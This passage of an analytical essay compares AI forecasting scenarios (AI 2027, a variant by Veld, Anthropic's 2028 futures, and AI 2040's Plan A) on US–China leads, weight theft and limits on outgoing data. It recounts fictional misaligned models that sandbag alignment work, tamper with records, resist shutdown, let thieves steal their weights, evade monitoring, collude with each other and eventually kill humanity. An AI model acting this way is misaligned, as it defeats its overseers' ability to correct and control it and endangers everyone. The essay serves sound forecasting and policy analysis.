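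A scenario can take the most likely outcome at every step and still be unlikely as a whole, because these doubts compound. If the group's numbers are right, a theft in 2027 has about a 15 percent chance of leading to both discovery within a month and an urgent push to level 5 within six months (0.469 × 0.328). *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 commentary by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, makes a similar point about the scenario's method. AI 2027 takes the most plausible next step each time, and Harms notes that plans made this way often turn out badly wrong because they leave no room for surprises. He was mostly discussing how fast AI would progress, but the point applies just as well to security.

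### Why China steals only one model

In the scenario, the discovery of the theft makes OpenBrain improve its security in time to protect its later models. If nobody had noticed, the attackers could have come back for the next model. The January group thought it slightly more likely than not that the theft would go unnoticed in the first month.

According to a footnote in AI 2027, OpenBrain protects Agent-3 by closing many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centers, which it can do quickly and with little disruption to its research. Agent-3's weights take up about 10 terabytes, so with fewer connections, a theft like that of Agent-2 would take more than three months. A top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would see the preparations.

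To limit a thief to 10 terabytes in three months, OpenBrain has to keep any leak below about 1.3 megabytes a second, slower than many home internet connections. That may be possible while Agent-3 works only for OpenBrain's own researchers, because text takes up little space. But in Dean's table the leading model shrinks to 5 terabytes by December, and a thief could copy that in about six weeks at the same speed, so OpenBrain would have to keep tightening its limits as its models got smaller.

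The supplement also has American companies restricting these connections in 2026, as the main step toward level 3. If OpenBrain had done much of this, the attackers could hardly have copied Agent-2 in under two hours. Perhaps it closed some connections in 2026 and many more after the theft. Either way, the story relies on a measure that was supposed to be partly in place already and did not prevent the theft.

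A second theft would also gain China less. After taking Agent-2, DeepCent is only two or three months behind OpenBrain, so a model that takes three months to steal is nearly useless when it arrives. Suppose DeepCent is two months behind, and the attackers start copying OpenBrain's best model in June and finish in September. By then, DeepCent's own best model is as good as OpenBrain's was in July, and therefore better than the stolen one.

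This argument is strong if copying does take three months. In an online discussion after the scenario came out, one reader thought it naive to expect China to succeed only once or twice when it already had insiders and knew how OpenBrain built its models. A contributor to the scenario replied that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible, and that the choice to include only one theft had been a toss-up. As the contributor remembered, the main reasons were that a second attempt would be costly and slow, and that it would help China little when it was already so close behind.

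Someone who reviewed the scenario before its release found it vaguely plausible that OpenBrain could reach security level 5 by December 2027 with a lot of help from AI, but expected China to steal from it again before then. Developers had started to train smaller models with more reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and better compression might shrink the files further. Limits on outgoing data give less protection when the files are smaller.

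The reviewer also thought that the security forecast had overlooked distillation. DeepCent already has Agent-2. If much of Agent-3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, spies who smuggled out enough of Agent-3's answers might help DeepCent train another model to match it, without copying the full weights. The reviewer expected this to make a moderate difference, and was unsure how much of a future model's ability would come from reinforcement learning. Secrets are harder to guard than answers, so by the time OpenBrain could protect its secrets at level 5, it should be able to prevent distillation too. In the forecast, OpenBrain reaches that level in December 2027 at the earliest, after it has built both Agent-3 and Agent-4.

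The reviewer's best guess was that China would steal the results of later reinforcement learning and probably another full set of weights. There wouldn't be many more thefts, because takeoff is so fast that OpenBrain builds only three main models before December and an operation lasting months can happen only a few times. That seems a better default than the story's single theft, which is likely only if the files are large, the theft is discovered quickly and outgoing data is tightly limited.

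Harms doubts that China would steal Agent-2 by February 2027. He thinks China is generally comfortable following closely behind and would gladly use spies to get algorithmic secrets, but would be less willing to sacrifice those spies for one set of weights. He expected that anyone who wanted a model like Agent-1 could get one free from Meta or another company within a few months, but Alexander wrote that the leading companies' models would stay a year or two ahead of the best open ones, which would make theft much more attractive.

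His doubts are about China's motives rather than its ability to steal the model, since MIRI's commentary predicts worse security at American labs than the scenario does and several spies in each of them. He also thinks the theft makes little difference to the overall story, because a Chinese move to nationalize its AI companies could provoke much the same American reaction. He may be right about the American reaction, but in AI 2027 the stolen model also cuts DeepCent's lag from six months to about two.

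## AI 2027: how a two-month lead decides both endings

In mid-2026, before the theft, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The estimate draws on the January 2025 release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, which had come out the month before. AI 2027 treats the true gap as wider, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and so had something as good as R1 well before o1's release.

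The table follows the lead from there into both endings. A dash means that the story gives no figure.

| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's share of world compute | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 6 months | 1.5 to 2 | – | – | 12% |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| September and October 2027 | 2 months | 50 to 70 | – | – | – |
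| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | 250 | – | – | – |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Roughly level | – | – | 50% | 10% |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | "Close behind" | 200 | 150 | – | – |

AI 2027 gives China a share of world compute close to the 12 percent estimated in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which puts the United States at 77 percent. The scenario makes a bolder assumption that China puts nearly all of its share into one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that a country's strength in AI depends on how much compute a single project has, and that DeepSeek has barely 1 percent of the world's. In the scenario, the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research in 2026 and sends most new chips to one secure site beside a nuclear power plant. American compute stays divided among competing companies, so the leading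 one has only a "modest compute lead" over China.

That lead may be larger than the table shows. According to the main text, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute by August 2027, but a footnote puts its share at 75 percent, with 60 percent at the secure site and 15 percent elsewhere. If the footnote is right, DeepCent has 7.5 percent of the world's compute, and OpenBrain has nearly three times as much rather than twice.

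### Why DeepCent falls behind again after the theft

When DeepCent gets the stolen Agent-2 in February 2027, it has a model about as good as OpenBrain's best. DeepCent takes about a month to get it running efficiently, because its chips are of several kinds, worse on average than OpenBrain's and harder to connect. Agent-2 is good at this sort of engineering and helps solve the problem, but it can't make up for DeepCent's shortage of chips.

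The shortage matters because running experiments takes more compute than running the AI researchers. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3, and 25 percent for experiments. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they have too little compute to test their ideas. DeepCent has even less compute, and in August it progresses at about half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit".

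AI 2027 doesn't explain how half the pace turns into a two-month lag, but a rough calculation gives about the same lag. OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 in January, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. If it rises in a straight line between those dates, OpenBrain completes about 60 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research between February and August, 25 of them by June. If DeepCent starts level with OpenBrain in February and moves at 40 percent of its pace, the ratio of their multipliers in August, it completes 24 months' worth by August, which is about where OpenBrain was in June.

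A lab can fall further behind in research while its lag in calendar time stays the same. DeepCent's multiplier in August is the same as OpenBrain's was in June, so DeepCent could go on repeating OpenBrain's progress two months later. The lag grows only if DeepCent takes longer over each stage than OpenBrain did. The story gives several reasons to expect that: DeepCent has fewer chips, the United States has tightened its export controls, and China has lost its last spy at OpenBrain, who had passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. In the race ending, the lag is three months by November.

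The research lead grows much faster than the calendar lead. In August, two months equal about 35 months of ordinary algorithmic research. By November, OpenBrain's multiplier has been at least 25 for three months, so its lead equals at least 75 months of ordinary research, or more than six years.

Comparing DeepCent with OpenBrain's American competitors suggests how much the theft helped DeepCent. The competitors never get Agent-2, and the models they release in July only approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are at least six months behind, while DeepCent is about two. The comparison is rough because the American companies may have better unreleased models, and DeepCent also has its spies' reports and state backing.

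### The committee's vote

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment research, as though Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks.

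The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind". In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the government responds to the outcry with an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

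The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project now depends on a model they can't trust. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or reached a treaty at the last minute. The CEO suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

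The story splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so two members switching sides would change the result.

DeepCent's lag is the same in both endings, so the lead can't explain why the votes differ. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears sway the vote toward slowing down. Another reason to keep going, according to a summary of AI 2027, is that the people making the decision would lose a lot of power if they slowed down. The short lead matters because it makes caution risky, or makes it seem risky. According to the summary, the theft added to this pressure by shortening America's lead.

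The opponents of a slowdown also leave out a plan the White House drew up in August in case America's lead was in danger. The government would take over the data centers of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. They may have had good reasons not to count on this plan, since, according to a footnote, it could become a political and legal nightmare if the companies' CEOs resisted. But the case against slowing down is weaker if the United States can replace a lost lead with compute, as it does in the slowdown ending.

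### The slowdown ending: losing the lead and buying it back

The committee keeps Agent-4 running at first. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the copies use to coordinate, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had largely figured out how AI models work internally and was hiding the results to use them to make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts it down and goes back to older models.

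The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, which people can follow. It is still misaligned, but the researchers would notice if it plotted anything substantial. It is also much less capable than Agent-4. AI 2027 has Safer-1 speeding up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain has spent October training a weaker model than it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up. This is roughly what a two-month lead implies, because if the leader stops, a follower that keeps up the leader's earlier pace will draw level in two months.

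In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to carry out a version of the August plan. He shuts down the AGI projects of the five largest trailing companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. The CEOs cooperate in exchange for a place in the merged project. America has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute, but 20 percentage points of that are too scattered or too important elsewhere to consolidate, so OpenBrain ends up with 50 percent and DeepCent has 10 percent.

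A fivefold advantage is harder to overcome now that AIs do all the research in both countries. Earlier, DeepSeek's researchers had made up for a lack of chips with good ideas. American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them also slow its work by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent by February. Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain too, but by less.

By January the researchers have used Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned. Safer-2 is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the change of course has set OpenBrain back about three months. That is one month more than its entire lead, and OpenBrain stays ahead only because of the merger. In February its next model, Safer-3, has a multiplier of 200, while DeepCent's model has 150.

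Those two figures are closer than the difference in compute would suggest. In August OpenBrain had twice DeepCent's compute and two and a half times its multiplier. In February it has about five times the compute, but its multiplier is only a third higher. This may be because the two companies' models were equally good in December and OpenBrain has had only two months to use its extra chips. AI 2027 describes OpenBrain as gaining its lead "slowly" but doesn't give the lead in months.

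The race keeps limiting what both sides can do about safety. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It chooses a quick alignment method that seems likely to work, but the method fails. In April 2028, OpenBrain has a superintelligent model called Safer-4. Some of its staff beg for more time because AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments that supposedly show the model is safe, but they don't get it because DeepCent is too close. The ending turns out well because Safer-4 is aligned, though the staff can't confirm this when they decide to continue.

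America gets the better of China through a deal between their AI models rather than a war. In July 2028 DeepCent's latest model, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray China. Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, so the deal gives them most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about a peace treaty that the two models have drafted as cover. OpenBrain's lead in compute and capability gives Safer-4 the better bargaining position, but the deal is possible only because China's model is misaligned.

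### The race ending: staying ahead and losing anyway

In the other ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, the warning signs disappear, and the model becomes more careful about hiding its goals. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November, when DeepCent is three months behind.

In AI 2027, China now badly wants both countries to slow down. Its leader fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders answer, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the President agrees.

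A month earlier, the argument against stopping was that the lead was too short. Now the lead is longer, and OpenBrain's leaders cite its length as a reason to continue. Aschenbrenner expected a comfortable lead to give America room for caution, but the people in charge also have to want to use that room. In this ending they don't, even when their rival offers to stop as well.

Agent-5 benefits from an arms race it didn't start. It tells the government that it could win the race if given more freedom, and it easily persuades officials who already want to beat China. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese models tell their military the same about America. Both countries let AI direct the construction of factories, robots and weapons.

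DeepCent-2 is also misaligned in this ending. It recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 serves the goals of the two models that designed it, although the governments believe it will serve both peoples. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

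China never overtakes the United States in this ending. The committee feared that a pause would give China control of the future, but the disaster starts with OpenBrain's own AI, which kept the United States ahead. The theft contributes by narrowing the American lead, which makes the race harder to stop. If OpenBrain's AI had been aligned, nothing China does with the stolen model would have destroyed the United States.

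### How much the authors claim for these numbers

The authors wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. They think its assumptions about alignment research are optimistic, and they describe the result as muddling through with a good deal of luck. OpenBrain's recovery from no lead in December to a small one in February is part of a story written to reach a good outcome, so it is weak evidence of how much of its lead a developer would lose in a real pause.

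The authors say that slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they don't recommend either ending as a whole or endorse many of the other decisions in either branch. They instead recommend *Plan A*, which Larsen told Axios would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

AI 2027 presents its numbers as uncertain. Its forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI starts to speed up its own development, and small errors compound. A footnote describes the highest multipliers for this speedup as "highly uncertain estimates". In a note added in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates (the dates they thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after)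 were somewhat later.

Uncertainty about the pace of progress affects the lead most directly. In AI 2027, OpenBrain automates all its coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence in December, but the authors think progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At the fast end, those nine months would shrink to less than two, and a rival two months behind would still be automating its coding when OpenBrain reached superintelligence. At the slow end, they would stretch to almost four years, and two months would be a small part of the race.

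## Three scenarios from 2026 with different leads and thefts

AI 2027 assumes one dominant American company, a single theft and a short lead over China. Three scenarios from 2026, by Veld, Anthropic and the team behind AI 2027, each change some of these assumptions.

### Veld: close rivals and a model that helps the thieves

Veld made two main changes to AI 2027. The original puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. Veld puts two of those competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only one month behind, because several American companies were close together when he wrote at the start of 2026. He also makes Agent-4 fight to survive when OpenBrain tries to shut down the misaligned model in the slowdown ending.

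He made three smaller changes as well:

- Alignment is slightly easier.
- The American government responds to takeoff somewhat more competently.
- AI's ability to persuade and manipulate people plays a larger part.

Veld kept AI 2027's dates, though he thinks events would unfold much the same way in 2030 or 2035 if takeoff were as fast. But he changed five assumptions at once, so you can't tell from the story what effect the one-month gap has by itself. He says one of the American companies succeeds at alignment partly because he is more optimistic about the problem than his colleagues.

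The first theft is close to the one in AI 2027. In early 2027 DeepCent is more than six months behind, and Chinese hackers steal Agent-2, which DeepCent retrains and calls Deep-1. The White House responds much as it does in AI 2027, but its response covers all three American companies. The companies accept the new rules but still put speed first, because any company that slows down will lose to the other two.

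Close competition also leads companies to release powerful models sooner, since they need revenue to pay for more compute. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its compute it uses for safety from 4 to 9 percent, while OpenBrain stays at 3 percent. Veld expects a close race to generally leave less for safety, but he gave this effect little weight because OpenBrain already devotes only 3 percent to alignment in AI 2027.

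In his story, the early releases do some good by alerting the public and the government to what AI can do. One reader doubted this and guessed that AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident before attitudes changed that much.

### Why the theft of Agent-4 is different

By September 2027 Agent-4 is far better at hacking than top experts, and it expects its developers to find out that it is misaligned. It could copy itself out of OpenBrain's data centers, but it would then have little compute, no alibi if someone caught it, and no powerful allies. Chinese attempts to steal weights are common, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work. It therefore lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence so well that even the hackers don't know they had help.

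DeepCent has Deep-1 study the stolen model, because Deep-1 already handles the company's security, writes its training code and chooses its experiments. Deep-1 is misaligned too. It gets around DeepCent's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and agrees to cooperate. The two models run hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout DeepCent's operations, and they arrange the copies so that each model depends on the other and neither gains by cheating.

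China stole Agent-2, a research tool that it could put to its own uses. China's leaders also have the weights of Agent-4, but they don't control what it does, because it chose to be stolen and has its own plans for China.

Besides the weights, the theft brings knowledge of OpenBrain's research, because Agent-4 did much of it and can explain it. Agent-4 gives Deep-1 many algorithmic insights, and within weeks Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4.

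Two of the defenses in AI 2027 fail in Veld's story. Nobody notices the loss of Agent-4, so OpenBrain doesn't tighten its security as it did after the theft of Agent-2. Dean also counted on very capable AI to do much of the security work, but that work gives Agent-4 the chance to let the thieves in. Veld doesn't explain how they copied such a large file within weeks. Presumably a model that runs the network's defenses could lift the limits on outgoing data.

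### How China gets ahead, and for how long

In October a whistleblower reveals the concerns about Agent-4, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 is aligned and concludes that Agent-4 isn't. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the results look ambiguous to human experts. The government decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and has OpenBrain shut it down.

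Chinese officials read the published results with help from Deep-1, which steers them toward the view that the Americans shut Agent-4 down because it refused to serve American ambitions. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution but keeps the improved Deep-1 and renames it Deep-2. In early November, the United States is behind China for the first time.

The theft alone would have brought China roughly level with the United States. China gets ahead because the United States then shuts down the model they both had, after DeepCent has transferred most of that model's abilities to another model.

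The American recovery takes about a month. NeuroMorph has already merged into Elaris, and the President has most of OpenBrain's compute sold to the merged company, which spends 20 percent of its compute on alignment and control. By early December the United States is narrowly ahead again. The close domestic race helps because it gives the country another good model to switch to. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to older models and takes about three months to regain the ground it gave up.

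Agent-4 has meanwhile copied itself to servers around the world. On November 5 it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States offers 15 percent of its AI compute to countries that let American inspectors check their data centers for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. By then, the American lead over China no longer indicates how far dangerous AI has spread.

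In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data center, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps advancing its AI. The three leading AIs negotiate a settlement. The countries publicly sign an arms control treaty that at first shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute. In a secret agreement, Deep-2 gets half of the resources in space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The AIs design Consensus-1, an idea Veld took from AI 2027, to enforce both agreements.

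Commenting on the story for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo thought the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty was too fast and a bit too optimistic, but said such things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He also conceded that Agent-4's failure to resist its shutdown was a flaw in AI 2027. Veld found it hard to predict whether the deal would hold or collapse into a world war. He had it hold largely because that version was easier to work out, so the peaceful ending is weak evidence about what would follow a second theft.

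### Anthropic: a lead of one to two years

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic put the United States at least several months ahead of China, though it called such estimates uncertain. It expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and described two scenarios for that year.

In the better scenario, the US government has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, disrupted distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks this would give democracies time to set the rules for AI and the leverage to win China's cooperation on safety.

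In the worse scenario, the government has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and this American lead brings no security advantage because China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces. China also exports cheap models that run on older chips. In its introduction to the paper, Anthropic describes Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but in the full scenario their models stay slightly worse.

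Anthropic also worries that a close race would make companies on both sides skip safety work. It cites a count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results.

### The evidence for 12 to 24 months

Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at the figure. Its case rests on compute:

- An analysis of company plans found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.
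- One study estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions.
- Executives at leading Chinese labs say that a shortage of chips is holding them back. One called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge".

The Huawei comparison leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese labs buy, rent or smuggle, which are the chips at issue. The executives know their own business well, but companies that want more chips have a reason to emphasize the shortage.

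Anthropic adds that a compute advantage compounds. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and the effect should grow as AI does more of the research. Anthropic uses this argument to answer the objection that a shortage of chips will force Chinese labs to invent more efficient methods.

RAND reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed about every eight months. At that rate, a country with an eleventh of its rival's compute would need roughly 28 months of algorithmic progress to match what the rival can train today, or less if its own compute grew in the meantime. That is consistent with a lead of 12 to 24 months.

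But the same method overestimates the recent lead. RAND's 2025 shares of world compute (77 percent for the United States, 12 percent for China) would imply a lead of up to 21 months, though by most estimates the real gap was much smaller. Anthropic says Chinese labs made up the difference with distillation and with chips that they smuggled in or used in other countries. The gap may also have been small because American compute is divided among several companies that have customers to serve, and because Chinese labs have talent that Anthropic itself calls world-class. If these reasons matter more, closing the loopholes would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic expects.

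### What counts as theft, and who benefits from the policy

Nobody steals weights in either of the futures Anthropic describes. The company calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage", but it asks lawmakers to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law is unclear.

Some of the chip use Anthropic wants to stop is also legal. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which would be smuggling. But American export law covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them, so it doesn't stop Alibaba and ByteDance from training models in Southeast Asian data centers. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic wrote.

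Anthropic's better future includes stronger cyber defenses, but none of its policy requests deals directly with securing weights. This is a serious omission, because if those policies worked, the longer US lead would give China more reason to steal the weights. A theft that takes three months is nearly useless to DeepCent in AI 2027, but a country 12 to 24 months behind would gain 9 to 21 months from it, erasing most of the lead.

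The policies would also help Anthropic's business. They would keep chips from its Chinese competitors, make its models harder to copy and have the government promote American AI in markets where cheap Chinese models might otherwise win. This commercial interest is a reason to want the missing calculation, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

An older article, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, similarly describes how AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China and argues that this idea serves their interests. One example is a full-page newspaper ad in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

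The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, also written before Anthropic's paper, raises the separate question of what the United States would do next if it built AGI a year or two before China, other than stand by while China catches up.

Anthropic's partial answer is to reject the idea of a finish line and expect the lead to reinforce itself, as allies, customers and researchers gather around the leading country. If that happens, China never catches up. If it doesn't, the United States has one or two years to set rules that China will still accept once the lead is gone. Anthropic doesn't explain how the United States would do that.

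### AI 2040: a deal in place of a lead

*Plan A* doesn't predict a lead like Anthropic's for anyone. It says that whoever wins the race probably won't "have much of a lead" and won't slow down alone to reduce the danger. Even with a short lead, the winner might have the world's only superintelligent AIs for "some months". *Plan A* says that is long enough for a handful of people, or even one person, to take over the world if the AIs obey them.

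Besides Plan A, the scenario has branches for Plans B, C, D and S, which the authors see as the main alternatives for the United States. In Plan D the race continues, and in Plan S governments ban large-scale AI research. The authors expect humans to lose control of their AIs if the race continues. If the companies somehow align their AIs, a tiny group ends up with unprecedented power. Neither danger depends on which country is ahead.

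In Plan A, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and stop large-scale AI research for about six months while they set up inspections. In the early 2030s, they let companies train better models under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s, they hold AI at about the level of the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. They allow superintelligence in 2040.

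In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains why China would agree. Its leaders share some of the American worries about AI, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Plan A stipulates that the United States would give up its lead once a series of alarming new models had convinced the government that it couldn't control events while the race continued. In AI 2027's race ending, the Americans refuse a treaty. Plan A depends on them accepting one before AI has taken over most of the research.

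### Hidden chips

The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centers where each side can audit the other, so they don't have to trust each other. According to Alexander, the team estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because large data centers are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

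A country that hid the other 1.5 percent of its chips could still run a secret project, but the team calculates that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This is one reason Plan A doesn't slow AI down for longer. Another is that treaties tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier over time.

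One reader was baffled by the estimate that a secret project would need more than ten years, because in the branch where the race continues, superintelligence comes about a year after the pause would have begun. The likely reason is that the project would have so little compute. If China has 12 percent of the world's compute, a project using 1.5 percent of China's share would have less than 0.2 percent of the world's total. A project that small could easily take ten times as long, but only if progress still requires large numbers of chips.

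The deal also has to prevent other kinds of lead. Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. The two governments therefore agree to confine the fastest growth to special zones that both can monitor.

### Guarding the weights and publishing the secrets

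During the slowdown, companies keep their weights in guarded data centers but publish nearly all their research, including algorithms and code. The authors want to protect the weights from state attackers because a leak would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. They don't think a leak would necessarily be fatal, though.

The data centers where companies train new models are allowed to send out only about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a thief with the whole connection could steal a 10-terabyte model in just under four months, about as long as Agent-3 from AI 2027 would take. Alexander writes that stealing a model over the network would take decades at the permitted speed, which can't be right for such a thief unless models become enormous. Under Plan A, however, users have to bid for the connection, and a thief with 1 percent of the capacity would need about 32 years.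 Anyone could also look at the traffic, because everything that goes out is copied to a public database.

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to guard their algorithmic secrets even before their weights. Plan A has them publish those secrets, although it agrees with him that secrets leak easily.

The paper roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full openness, and 47 percent if researchers worked inside a secure area but could come and go. The figure for full openness is below 100 percent because some advances, such as very large training datasets, are hard to pass on. To reduce the leak to 14 percent, governments would have to keep researchers inside the data centers and cut off their communication with the outside.

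Secrecy would have serious drawbacks and stop only part of the leak. Openness would let outside experts check whether a model is safe, and it would give companies less reason to race for new methods, since they couldn't keep them to themselves. The two governments hold back the development of new algorithms to limit what secret projects can learn, and let most progress come from more compute.

### Objections to the deal

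The most serious objection to this openness came from a commenter in an online discussion of *Plan A*, who warned that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that people could build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centers would then be useless. The commenter wanted governments to limit advanced research to people with security clearances, and to place Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese labs.

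Someone replied that both governments would then know about such an algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from everyone else but wouldn't stop either government from breaking the deal. One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter limits but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The author also called Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

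*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness but argues that it is only half a deal, because it details how the two countries would see each other's compute but has no real procedure for making decisions. The countries would have to keep agreeing on how far to raise the limit on AI, and a lasting disagreement could restart the race even if neither cheated.

### Why the authors moved on from AI 2027

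*Plan A* stands by the warning in AI 2027 that the race leads to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It says the heads of the leading AI companies probably understand the danger and carry on because they consider themselves the lesser evil. It declines to recommend a lesser evil with such a high chance of disaster and sets out a desirable alternative instead. In an interview with Axios, Larsen called the current path a "really scary status quo".

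Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the result as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions. The economy would still roughly double every year that decade, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The group's purpose has changed more than its view of the race. According to its launch announcement, the race would now produce superintelligence in 2030 rather than late 2027, but the group still expects the winner to have a short lead and not use it for safety. It intends only the consequences of the deal as a forecast.

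The Plan A team chose to write another scenario because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says the team still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. He wants supporters of other plans to write scenarios too, since none of those plans has been worked out in public in nearly as much depth.

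| Scenario | Lead | Theft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veld | OpenBrain is one month ahead of its American rivals and over six months ahead of China. China is briefly ahead in November 2027. | China steals Agent-2 openly, then Agent-4 without anyone noticing and with the model's help. | A treaty stops the race, and misaligned AIs get three quarters of space. |
| Anthropic, better future | The United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. | No weight theft. The government curbs distillation and chip smuggling. | Democracies set the rules for AI. |
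| Anthropic, worse future | The United States is a few months ahead in 2028. | No weight theft. Chinese labs rely on distillation and American chips. | China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply. |
| *Plan A* | The winner has some months if the race continues. Under the deal, both countries advance together. | Companies guard their weights and publish their algorithms. | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, after a decade of work on alignment. |

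## How long leads between AI developers have lasted

The scenarios assume leads from one month, between the American companies in Veld's story, to two years, the most that Anthropic hopes for over China. Measured leads are mostly at the short end of that range. The top American companies have usually been within a few months of each other, and most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to eight months behind the American leaders. These figures depend a lot on which tests people use and how they turn scores into months.

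### American companies against each other

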